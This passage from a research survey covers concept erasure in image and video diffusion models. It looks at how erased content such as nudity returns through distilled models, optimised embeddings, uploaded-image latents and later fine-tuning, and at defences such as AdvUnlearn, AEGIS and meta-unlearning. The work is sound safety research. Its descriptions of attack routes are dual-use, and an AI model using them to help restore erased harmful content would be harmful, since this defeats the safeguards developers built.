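Many services now use distilled models, which learn to reproduce in one to four large steps what a slower model does in 28 or 50. Ziv and Sharif tested whether erasure still works on them, using two pairs of slow and distilled models. The first pair was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its fast version, Turbo. For the second, they distilled FLUX.1-dev themselves with a lighter method called SCFM. They generated five images for each of 1,000 prompts from a collection of explicit requests. The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity.

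| Edit | SD 3.5 Large, 28 steps | SD 3.5 Turbo, 4 steps | FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | FLUX SCFM, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

The fast models produced more nudity before and after every edit. Their higher starting point accounts for part of the gap after editing. ESD removed 78% of the nudity from FLUX.1-dev and 74% from its fast version, and UCE removed a larger share from Turbo (30%) than from Large (24%). EraseAnything was the clearest failure, removing 39% from Large but only 7% from Turbo.

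Reducing the number of steps can also weaken an edit without any distillation. Cutting FLUX.1-dev from 50 steps to 16 after an EraseAnything edit raised the nudity rate from 8.2% to 10.0%. A developer who tests an edit only at the default setting may therefore underestimate how often the removed content appears when users lower the number of steps.

Ziv and Sharif tried erasing nudity from FLUX.1-dev before distilling it into a faster model. They also trained an EraseAnything adapter on each slow model and loaded it onto the fast one. Neither approach made a fast model as safe as the edited slow one, although the transferred adapter came closest.

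They then looked for the cause. Speed and erasure don't seem to conflict directly, because the gradients of ESD's loss and of SCFM's were almost perpendicular. Two other differences stood out:

- **Sensitivity.** Small random changes to the latent or the weights altered Turbo's predictions about twice as much as Large's. For FLUX Schnell, another fast model, the effect was four to five times that in FLUX.1-dev. An edit is itself a change to the weights, so it can easily disturb such a model.
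- **A distorted target direction.** ESD pushes against the difference between the predictions with and without the target's name. For "nudity", this difference in Turbo had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to the one in Large. For Schnell and FLUX.1-dev, the similarity was 0.07. It was also longer, by up to 3.9 times in Turbo and 5 times in Schnell.

Guidance probably causes much of the second difference. Fast models such as Turbo are trained to output predictions that already include guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the name. In the earlier example, an entry was predicted as 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, and ESD's training target was −0.1. If distillation builds in a guidance scale of 3.5, the prediction with the name becomes 0.2 + 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.25, and ESD's target becomes 0.2 − 1.05 = −0.85. Raising the guidance input of FLUX.1-dev from 1 to 3.5 made the difference between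 the predictions with and without the name 3.6 times as long.

Ziv and Sharif acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. FLUX SCFM was hardly more sensitive than FLUX.1-dev, and its direction was much less distorted (a similarity of 0.64), yet EraseAnything still left twice as much nudity in its images.

The paper's own method, DICE, keeps ESD's loss and EraseAnything's attention penalty but changes two things. ESD normally trains on partly generated latents. In a four-step model, most of these are very noisy, and the distortion is worst at high noise levels. DICE instead trains on a finished picture of the target mixed with a random amount of noise. It also keeps the edited model's predictions close to those of the unedited fast model, rather than continuing ordinary training.

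DICE reduced nudity from 32.3% to 3.2% on Turbo and from 23.5% to 4.6% on Schnell, with little loss on a benchmark that predicts human preferences. Using the ordinary training target in place of the second change raised Turbo's figure to 12.5%. A second detector, Stable Diffusion's safety checker, still flagged 43.1% of Turbo's images after DICE, down from 66.5%. The true rate is uncertain, but DICE beat the other methods on both detectors. The team tested only nudity and violence, so DICE may not work equally well for artists or celebrities.

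### Autoregressive images and video

Autoregressive generators build a picture piece by piece, or from coarse to fine, without removing noise, so methods based on noise predictions or velocities cannot be used on them. But one such model, Switti-AR, takes in text through cross-attention, so Zhou and colleagues could apply Uni-AdaVD to its cross-attention values. Uni-AdaVD reduced nudity detections from 86 to 31, compared with 48 for UCE and 59 for SPM, and changed ordinary pictures the least. The evidence is weak because the unedited model produced so little nudity and the comparison left out EAR and VCE, two methods designed for autoregressive models.

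Uni-AdaVD also works on video. In CogVideoX, which uses joint attention, it changes only the text values. The table compares it with VideoEraser, a method made for video, by the percentage of videos that violated each safety category.

| Category | Unedited | VideoEraser | Uni-AdaVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal abuse | 26.16% | 16.90% | 13.88% |
| Racism | 56.62% | 18.33% | 9.17% |
| Sexual content | 28.79% | 4.73% | 6.44% |
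| Terrorism | 72.00% | 32.00% | 28.00% |
| Violence | 63.33% | 24.51% | 23.45% |

More than a quarter of the terrorism prompts still produced a violation, so neither method would be enough by itself. These rates also don't measure video quality, and a nearly still clip can easily pass a test for violence. Fan and colleagues report that VideoEraser often produces such clips, in which the requested action never happens, and that another method, T2VUnlearning, can remove the main subject along with the target.

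Erased content can also gradually reappear as a video goes on. To counter this, *EraseAnything++* first erases the target in a few reference frames, then carries the change through the layers that link frames over time.

### Audio and language models

Bau and colleagues predicted in 2020 that people would want to rewrite audio and language models too. The evidence that such edits work is much weaker for audio than for images. Uni-AdaVD's tests cover images and video but not sound, and we can't assume that an image method will transfer. Many voice generators copy a speaker from a short recording, so an edit that targets the speaker's name wouldn't prevent this. A company's claim that its product won't imitate a certain singer proves little, since a filter on prompts would have the same visible effect. To show removal, the company would have to test the model without its filters, using recordings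 of the erased voice and of similar voices that the model should still be able to imitate.

Methods that subtract a learned change can also be applied to language models, which have weights and adapters but no noise prediction to redirect. MAAT showed this with newly taught facts. It was much less selective than the best edits for celebrities in image models, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. It also doesn't solve the harder problem of removing something a language model learned in its original training.

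## Whether a removal holds under unusual prompts and inputs

A model that no longer draws a church when the prompt says "church" may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. Tests with ordinary prompts can't distinguish between the two. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, therefore tested seven ways of editing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with inputs that reach the concept by other routes. (They are a different team from the one that developed MACE.)

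### Avoidance and removal

As in the derivation of ESD, the probability of an image x given a prompt for the concept c depends on how likely x is without a prompt and how clearly it shows c:

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) P(c | x)

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues describe two ways an edit could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the prompt's guidance, so the target's name no longer leads towards images of the target, but the model is still about as likely as before to produce such images without a prompt. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers P(x), the probability of producing those images without a prompt, and leaves the guidance intact.

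Suppose churches make up 1% of the pictures that a model draws without a prompt, and the word "church" raises this to 95%, multiplying the odds of a church by 1,881. Pure avoidance cancels the word's effect but leaves the unprompted share at 1%, so another input that multiplies the odds by the same amount would bring the share back to 95%. If removal had instead cut the unprompted share to one in a million, that input would raise it to only 0.2%.

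Removal in this sense is a matter of degree. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) similarly counts an image as forgotten when the model can no longer generate it with reasonable likelihood.

### Seven edits under several kinds of test

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They generated more than 100,000 images, using four main kinds of input:

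- Optimised text. A search adjusts either an artificial word vector (an embedding) or the words of a prompt until the edited model draws the target again.
- Partly masked images. The edited model receives a picture of the target with the middle missing and fills in the gap.
- Half-finished images. The original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the edited model does the rest.
- Added noise. Extra randomness during generation lets the model reach images that it would normally miss.

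The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better. STEREO is a fine-tuning method designed to resist such tests.

| Method | Name only | Optimised embedding | Optimised prompt | Half-finished, 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
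| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

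All seven methods look successful when the prompt is only the target's name. Their results differ sharply when tested with an optimised embedding, and the three methods that resist it also damage unrelated concepts the most. Gradient ascent did not ruin the model completely in this experiment because the team stopped it after at most 60 steps.

A method can pass one test and fail another. With RECE, the target came back in only 7.2% of images under optimised prompts, but in 58.2% with an optimised embedding. STEREO did as well as task vectors against embeddings but much worse on half-finished images. It completed the target in only 3.2% of cases after five steps by the original model, but in 21.2% after ten. A half-finished image already contains something of the target, which could explain part of this result, but not all of it, because gradient ascent completed the target in only 3.2% of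 cases after the same ten steps.

The results for masked images are harder to interpret because the mask covered only about a fifth of each picture, so the classifier may have recognised the object from its surroundings. It recognised the target in 62% to 69% of pictures for every edited model, compared with 78% for the unedited one. CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone, which are more informative, were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors and 22.7 for STEREO. Task vectors therefore did only slightly better than UCE at keeping the target out of the masked area, despite their strong results against optimised embeddings.

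The team made 24 images for each prompt and counted only the one closest to the target, so the figures for added noise don't give the chance that a single image will show the target. Even so, common generation settings that include some randomness brought back the target in 13% to 21% of images for UCE and the two versions of ESD. A developer who tests an edit only with settings that add no noise between steps could miss this.

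UCE and ESD models still produce the target when tested with half-finished images or added noise. Neither test involves searching for an embedding, so these results avoid the objection that an optimised embedding might assemble a church from walls, windows and a spire without the model having kept any concept of a church. A further test steered generation with a separate classifier trained to detect the target, and found traces of it even in models that had resisted the other tests.

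The images that edited models produce in place of the target fit the same division. As the edits became stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one replacement, whereas those edited with ESD produced a variety of images. One would expect this if removal leaves the guidance pointing towards a region where the target is no longer likely, and the model ends up at the nearest likely alternative. However, the division isn't clean, and the evidence for it comes from one old model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

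### Learned words and existing pictures

Some of these inputs resemble those from ordinary users. Personalisation tools learn a new word vector from a few pictures, so that a user can ask for images of, say, a particular dog. Editing tools often convert an existing picture into a noisy latent and generate a new version from it. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether erased concepts return through either kind of input.

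The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested ESD, UCE and Receler, the adapter method that trains against an opponent. The targets were ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. Some inputs were prepared with access to the edited model, and others with access only to an unedited model of the same design. When the input was a latent, the prompt was empty. The table gives the share of images in which an object detector found the target.

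| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts (Ring-A-Bell) | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, from the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, from the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent of a picture, from the unedited model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent of a picture, from the edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

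Receler's training protects it against adversarial prompts and embeddings from another model, but not against latents. The target was less likely to return from a latent when the prompt named it than when the prompt was empty, but the rate with the target named still exceeded 50% for every method when the latent came from the edited model. The edits evidently still respond to the name, which an empty prompt doesn't contain.

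Results for latents are weaker evidence of what a model has retained than results for embeddings. A latent already contains information about a picture of the target, so the model may be able to reconstruct that picture even if it cannot generate the target from scratch. The user also needs such a picture, but the attack is still a problem for image-editing services, where people routinely upload pictures. VisualErase withstood a comparable attack on Van Gogh's style, which suggests that better edits are possible.

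Weng and colleagues propose a remedy, IRECE, that needs no training. At one step during generation, it does the following:

1. It adds up the cross-attention maps for the target's name and marks every location where the total exceeds a threshold.
2. It replaces the latent at those locations with fresh random noise.
3. The edited model continues from there, and fills the space with something else.

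When the latents came from the edited model and the prompt was empty, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. In the sample pictures, airplanes and ships mostly disappeared, and cats and dogs turned into something else. The surroundings changed little.

Those are large improvements, but the target still appears in at least a third of the images. IRECE's largest gains also come when the user has the edited weights and could switch IRECE off. It makes more sense for a company that runs its own editing service and wants to catch uploads from people who have only an unedited model. Finding the target by location should work better for an airplane than for a painter's style, which covers the whole picture.

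### Training against the inputs that still work

Receler's approach of training against an opponent comes from research on image classifiers, where it is known as adversarial training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied how to apply it to ESD. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between two tasks. It first searches for a text input c* that makes the edited model behave as the original did when asked for the target. It then updates the weights to minimise

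L_ESD(c*) + γ‖e_new(r) − e_old(r)‖²

where L_ESD(c*) is ESD's loss with c* in place of the target's name, r is a prompt for a retained concept, and γ sets how strongly the method protects such concepts. The retained prompts come from a list of 243, such as "a photo of" followed by an object. A language model removes any prompts related to the target from the list beforehand.

The second term is necessary because the search alone does a lot of damage. The table shows how the method developed, with nudity as the target. Attack success is the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, a different search for adversarial prompts from the one used in training. Lower is better in both columns, and the unedited model's FID is 16.70.

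| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |

When the edit was made to the denoiser, protecting other concepts cancelled most of the gain in robustness. Moving the edit to the text encoder improved both. Other targets were easier to remove robustly. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style, compared with 36% for ESD, and 6% of the time for churches, compared with 60%. FID was lower than ESD's in both cases.

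Training is slow because every update requires a new 30-step search. At 78.57 seconds per update, the 1,000 updates take about 22 hours on one A6000 processor. A version with one search step takes about three and a half hours, but attack success for nudity rises to 28.87%.

The edited text encoder also works in related models without further training, but its effectiveness varies. It reduced attack success from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. Once the model is public, a user can undo the removal by putting the original encoder back.

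AdvUnlearn trains against prompts, and *SuMa* (2025) reports that it remains vulnerable to learned embeddings. STEREO, from Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *STEREO*, holds up better. It separates the search from the final edit, in two stages:

1. Adversarial training identifies inputs through which the target can return. The aim is to search thoroughly before settling on an edit.
2. A single round of fine-tuning then erases the target, using an objective that includes an anchor to limit the damage to other concepts.

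Srivatsan and colleagues compared STEREO with seven other methods and report that it largely preserves the model's usefulness. Independent tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues support the claim that STEREO resists learned embeddings, but not that it preserves usefulness, since accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 52.8%, about the same as for gradient ascent. *SuMa* also finds that STEREO's resistance comes with lower image quality. SuMa's own method tries to avoid this by mapping the whole set of directions that represent a narrow target onto those of a closely related concept, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. The paper reports that attacks succeed about as often against this method as against STEREO.

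### Reducing the cost to other concepts

Li, Li and colleagues observe in *AEGIS* (ICLR 2026) that a single word represents a whole concept poorly. They compared the noise predictions for "nudity" and four related words. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. Erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the predictions for the first two words much more than those for the other three.

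AEGIS therefore replaces the word in ESD's formula with an artificial vector c′ and trains towards

e_uncond − h(e_old(c′) − e_uncond)

The program searches for a vector c′ whose prediction under the original model is close to both the original model's prediction for the target and the edited model's current prediction for it. Such a vector is meant to lie near the centre of the concept, so that moving away from it also affects related words. Adding this change alone to ESD reduced attack success for nudity from 76.05% to 26.06%. The full method also trains against adversarial inputs, as AdvUnlearn does.

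To protect other concepts, AEGIS uses no retained prompts or pictures. It instead discourages the weights θ from moving away from their original values θ₀. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasing loss and g_r = θ − θ₀ the gradient of the penalty. If their dot product is negative, the erasing step would carry the weights further from the original, and the program uses the combined gradient

g = g_e + λg_r, with λ = −ω(g_e·g_r)/‖g_r‖²

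If the two don't conflict, λ is zero. At ω = 1, this is the *EraseAnything++* projection with no damage allowed, which turned (1, 0) into (0.64, 0.48) in the earlier example. At ω = 0.5, the result is (0.82, 0.24), which allows some further movement. Training starts at ω = 0 so that erasure comes first, then gradually increases ω.

Both parts of the method matter. Without the artificial vector, attack success for nudity was 52.11%, compared with 8.45% for the full method. Applying the penalty without the projection raised attack success to 26.24% and worsened FID from 17.43 to 19.84. Replacing the penalty with training on COCO objects made less difference, with attack success at 9.93% and FID at 18.15.

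Li, Li and colleagues report much better results for AEGIS than for AdvUnlearn, but they use the version of AdvUnlearn that edits the denoiser, because all their other baselines edit it too. The version that edits the text encoder is a stronger baseline. The next table compares its published results with those of AEGIS, listing attack success under UnlearnDiffAtk and then FID.

| Target | ESD | AdvUnlearn, text encoder | AEGIS |
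|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% / 18.18 | 21.13% / 19.34 | 8.45% / 17.43 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% / 18.71 | 2% / 16.96 | 12% / 17.25 |
| Churches | 60% / 20.95 | 6% / 18.06 | 6% / 19.06 |

AEGIS is clearly better than AdvUnlearn for nudity, probably the most important of the three concepts. For Van Gogh it is worse on both measures, and for churches it is equally robust but has a higher FID. P4D, another search for adversarial prompts, succeeded more often, in 12% of cases for nudity, 36% for Van Gogh and 28% for churches. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity rose to 26.76%, which the team attributes to a different text encoder and more entangled concepts.

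S-GRACE, the method from *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), mainly aims to make the adversarial search more efficient. It uses the relationships between meanings in CLIP's text encoder to find strong adversarial embeddings from a single sample, where other methods need more. It also chooses the anchor automatically and protects concepts other than the target. Erasing a concept takes four minutes. The paper reports the best robustness to date across nine concepts, covering sexual content, styles and objects, with good image quality. It also reports that the advantage shrinks as the search uses more samples, and that CCE, an attack that uses learned embeddings, still works.

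### How much of the trade-off remains

These defences have considerably eased the trade-off between image quality and robustness to adversarial prompts. Attacks brought back nudity in 73% of cases after removal with ESD, but in only 8% with AEGIS, which also has a slightly better FID. In 2023, that level of robustness came with far worse images. SalUn, for example, reached 11% on the same test, but its FID was 33.62.

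But FID may make the improvement look larger than it is. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, STEREO's FID after erasing nudity was 18.27, almost the same as ESD's. When Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased objects and styles and then checked individual concepts, STEREO had preserved far fewer of those concepts than ESD. The two tests erased different targets, so the results don't contradict each other, but a model can evidently keep producing good pictures for everyday captions while losing the ability to draw particular things. AEGIS and S-GRACE need the same concept-by-concept check to show whether they avoid STEREO's losses.

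There has been much less progress against learned embeddings. In the tests on objects, gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO resisted them best, but all three did substantial harm to unrelated concepts. S-GRACE reports less damage but remains vulnerable to this kind of attack.

How much this matters depends on what users can submit. A company that accepts only text can reasonably choose AdvUnlearn or AEGIS, because its customers cannot enter an embedding or a latent. If it also accepts pictures, it needs an edit that withstands latents too, and Receler's prompt-based training did not provide this. A company that publishes the weights must expect every kind of input and, for now, either accept more damage to other concepts or assume that a determined user can recover the target.

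## Whether a removal survives later fine-tuning

When a company publishes a model's weights, people can train the model as well as prompt it. DreamBooth, a popular technique, teaches a model one new subject, such as the user's dog, from a handful of pictures. Other users train LoRAs for a drawing style or a cast of characters. Most of these users have no interest in the concept the developer erased, but their training changes or adds to the weights that hold the edit, and can accidentally undo it.

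### Seven methods before and after fine-tuning

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, measured this resurgence for seven erasure methods. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and four kinds of unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on pictures of the same general kind that did not show the target. After the celebrity edit, they trained the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. After the object edit, they trained it on pictures of things like trout, roses and lobsters.

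Three of the methods have not come up before. SDD moves the model's prediction for the target's name towards its prediction without a prompt. SHS, like SalUn, first selects the weights that matter most for the target. EraseDiff treats erasing and preserving as two nested optimisation problems. Each table cell gives the share of images in which a classifier found the target, before and after the extra fine-tuning.

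| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | n/a |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
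| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Some of these edits had failed before the fine-tuning began. SDD and SalUn left many celebrities recognisable, SHS and SalUn left many objects recognisable, and more than half of the images still showed unsafe content after ESD, UCE or SalUn. UCE's small rise in unsafe content is therefore little evidence of stability, because there was hardly any erasure to reverse. The effect of fine-tuning is clearest where the edit worked at first. EraseDiff had removed the three objects almost completely, but fine-tuning on other objects brought them back in nearly every image. ESD removed unsafe content much better from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe content from 15.5% to 78.0%.

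The Iron Man results are less certain, since they come from only five prompts and vary a lot between runs. Suriyakumar and colleagues also left out cases where the edit had ruined the model, such as SDD on unsafe content, because a model that produces only noise would pass any test of this kind.

Their fine-tuning data was only loosely unrelated to the target, since portraits of Jimmy Carter have much in common with portraits of an erased actor. A user who trains a model on pictures of his dog might see less resurgence. But George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that erased concepts return after fine-tuning with general or unrelated prompts. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in language models.

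### What makes an edit more or less stable

UCE's removal of celebrities and objects survived a harder test. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned most of the other models with LoRA, but LoRA produced no resurgence after UCE, so they trained all of the UCE model's weights instead. Training only its cross-attention layers, which UCE edits, made no real difference either.

They suspect that the erasure survives fine-tuning because UCE maps the target's own keys and values directly to those of a general concept. MACE's closed-form stage edits the words around the target, and its adapters come from ordinary training, so further training may reverse them more easily. UCE seems less stable, though, for concepts that don't depend on a name. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) used UCE to erase nudity and then fine-tuned the model on harmless pictures for 300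 steps. The share of nude images rose from 16.9% to 26.8%.

Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence worse for ESD but not for the other six methods. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used ESD to erase a single celebrity or Iron Man, training the cross-attention layers protected best against resurgence, and training all the remaining layers as well added little.

Very little fine-tuning is enough to bring back some of what was removed. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 steps on 250 pictures raised recognition of them to 12%, and 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures raised it to 16%. Many personal fine-tuning runs are longer than that.

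After fine-tuning, an erased concept can also appear in response to prompts that don't mention it. For example, a model from which MACE had erased automobiles generated an automobile for the prompt "a photo of an airplane". This happened in fewer than 1% of prompts for every method, and never for SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff.

### A linear model of resurgence

To explain why training on other pictures should restore a concept, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler denoiser, a single matrix W that predicts the noise in x as Wx. The noisy input is the usual mixture of a clean picture x₀ and random noise ε, written here as

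x = √a x₀ + √(1 − a) ε

where a runs from near 0 (almost pure noise) to near 1 (almost no noise). The erased concept is a set of directions C, and the erasure is perfect, so Wx never has any component in C. The gradients from the fine-tuning pictures span another set of directions, S.

The result depends on the overlap γ between S and C. Project every vector of length one in S onto C, and γ is the smallest squared length that remains. If C is the direction (1, 0) and S is the direction (0.1, 0.995), the projection has length 0.1 and γ is 0.01. The paper gives two lower bounds:

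gradient in C ≥ 2√(1 − a)·√γ

weight change in C ≥ 2√(1 − a)·√γ / (aλ + 1 − a)

Here λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures in the erased directions. With a = 0.5, γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the gradient bound is 0.14 and the bound on the weight change is 0.26. However, the lemma behind the second bound has an extra factor of two in the denominator, so the proof supports only 0.13. If γ is above zero, fine-tuning pushes some weight back into the erased directions.

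The denominator measures how sharply the training loss curves in those directions. Where the loss curves gently, a small gradient moves the weights a long way. At a = 0.9, with less noise, the gradient bound falls to 0.06 but the bound on the weight change rises to 0.33. A concept that hardly varies in the fine-tuning pictures, and so seems irrelevant to them, can therefore come back more strongly than the small gradient suggests.

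The paper defines the overlap term γ as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix on the whole space. This is zero whenever S leaves out any direction, so the definition works only if the matrix is restricted to S. Even then, if S contains any direction perpendicular to C, γ is zero and neither bound guarantees anything. This always happens when S has more dimensions than C.

In the model, resurgence has a simpler cause than the bounds suggest. Random noise has a component in every direction, but the erased model predicts none in C, so it makes an error there on every picture. Training on any picture corrects that error. An intermediate step of the proof shows that if C is one direction, the gradient along it has size 2√(1 − a), or 1.41 at a = 0.5, whatever the pictures contain.

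Real models are not linear, and a real edit doesn't stop the denoiser from removing noise in certain directions. The analysis makes it plausible that harmless training can reverse an edit, but it can't predict how much of a concept will return in Stable Diffusion or explain why UCE's edits lasted when ESD's did not.

### Fine-tuning on the target itself

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested how easily someone can deliberately restore an erased concept. They erased ten kinds of object and five artists' styles with ESD and UCE, then briefly fine-tuned the models towards the erased concepts. In the ESD models, recognition of the objects rose from 0.5% to between 47% and 77%, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. In the UCE models, it rose from 11% to about half or more, so UCE's stability against unrelated training evidently doesn't extend to training on the erased concept.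 Restoring one object took less than seven minutes on a consumer graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress a concept without eliminating it. This fits the evidence that most edits steer a model away from a concept without removing it, but their experiment can't establish the point alone. Fine-tuning on pictures of churches would teach churches even to a model that had never been trained on them, so recovery shows retained knowledge only if it is faster than first-time learning. They did not test such a model. In some of the style tests, the score after fine-tuning was several times the unedited model's, which suggests that the training was teaching the style, not just restoring it.

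Image classifiers provide cleaner evidence, because in them the concept returns after fine-tuning on data that contains no examples of it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made classifiers forget particular training examples, which cut accuracy on those examples to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retained examples alone raised it to nearly 100%, so the information must still have been in the weights. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* suggests that it remains in the network's internal features. Many unlearning methods leave these features largely unchanged and succeed mainly because the final classifying layer no longer matches them, a mismatch that a little fine-tuning can repair.

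### Meta-unlearning

If fine-tuning can undo an edit, a developer can simulate the fine-tuning in advance and train against the result. Gao and colleagues do this with a method called meta-unlearning. They argue that a model relearns nudity quickly partly because it retains related harmless concepts, such as skin. Their method is designed to degrade those concepts if someone fine-tunes the model on the removed content.

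It can follow almost any erasure method, and repeats three steps:

1. Copy the erased model and fine-tune the copy for a few steps on pictures of the target.
2. Measure the copy's error on those pictures, and how much its error on retained concepts has risen.
3. Adjust the original weights so that both numbers would be higher next time, while keeping the concept erased.

For a small fine-tuning step of size τ, this amounts to minimising

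−L_target + τ‖g_target‖² + τζ g_target·g_retain

where L_target is the error on the target's pictures, g_target and g_retain are the gradients of the errors on target and retained pictures, and ζ is a constant. The squared term shrinks the gradient that relearning would follow, so relearning starts slowly. The last term pushes the two gradients to point in opposing directions. Suppose g_target is (1, 0) and g_retain is (0.6, 0.8). A fine-tuning step of 0.1 that lowers the error on the target also lowers the error on retained concepts, by 0.06. If training turns g_retain into (−0.6, 0.8), the same step raises that error by 0.06, and whoever is relearning the target damages the rest of the model.

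The next table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images that contained nudity. The unedited model's rate was 97.2%. Both fine-tuning runs lasted 300 steps.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After harmless pictures | After varied nude pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% |
| ESD-u with meta-unlearning | 0% | 4.2% | 26.1% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.4% | 4.2% | 25.4% |

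Meta-unlearning protects well against harmless fine-tuning, though part of its advantage is that it removes more nudity in the first place. It only slows deliberate relearning. Even with meta-unlearning, fine-tuning on a set of pictures made from a single prompt brought the nudity rate back to 38.0% for ESD-u and 43.0% for UCE.

The evidence that related knowledge collapses is thin. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one protected model on nude pictures and prompted it with "woman" after each step. After one step, the image had no human features, but by the twelfth the model was already drawing women again, at low quality. The sample pictures show no such collapse after harmless fine-tuning, as an ordinary user would want. The extra training raised FID from 17.59 to 19.20 for UCE and from 16.01 to 16.98 for ESD-u.

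### ResAlign

Meta-unlearning rehearses only fine-tuning on the target, whereas most users train on something else. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, propose ResAlign, which rehearses many kinds of ordinary fine-tuning. It minimises

L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

θ stands for the model's weights and θ_FT for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run. L_harm is low when the model is bad at denoising harmful pictures, so minimising it is gradient ascent on those pictures. R keeps the predictions for retained prompts close to the original model's. The bracket is the harm that comes back during fine-tuning.

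The difficulty is to work out how a change in θ affects θ_FT, which depends on it through many training steps. Tracking every step would take too much memory. ResAlign instead assumes that fine-tuning stays near its starting point, and treats θ_FT as the weights θ′ that minimise

L_FT(θ′) + ½‖θ′ − θ‖²

where L_FT is the fine-tuning loss. The influence of θ then depends only on the end of the run. Take a single weight and a fine-tuning loss with curvature 0.5. Moving the starting weight by 1 moves the final weight by 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. For millions of weights, the program finds the equivalent factor by repeated approximation, and five rounds are enough.

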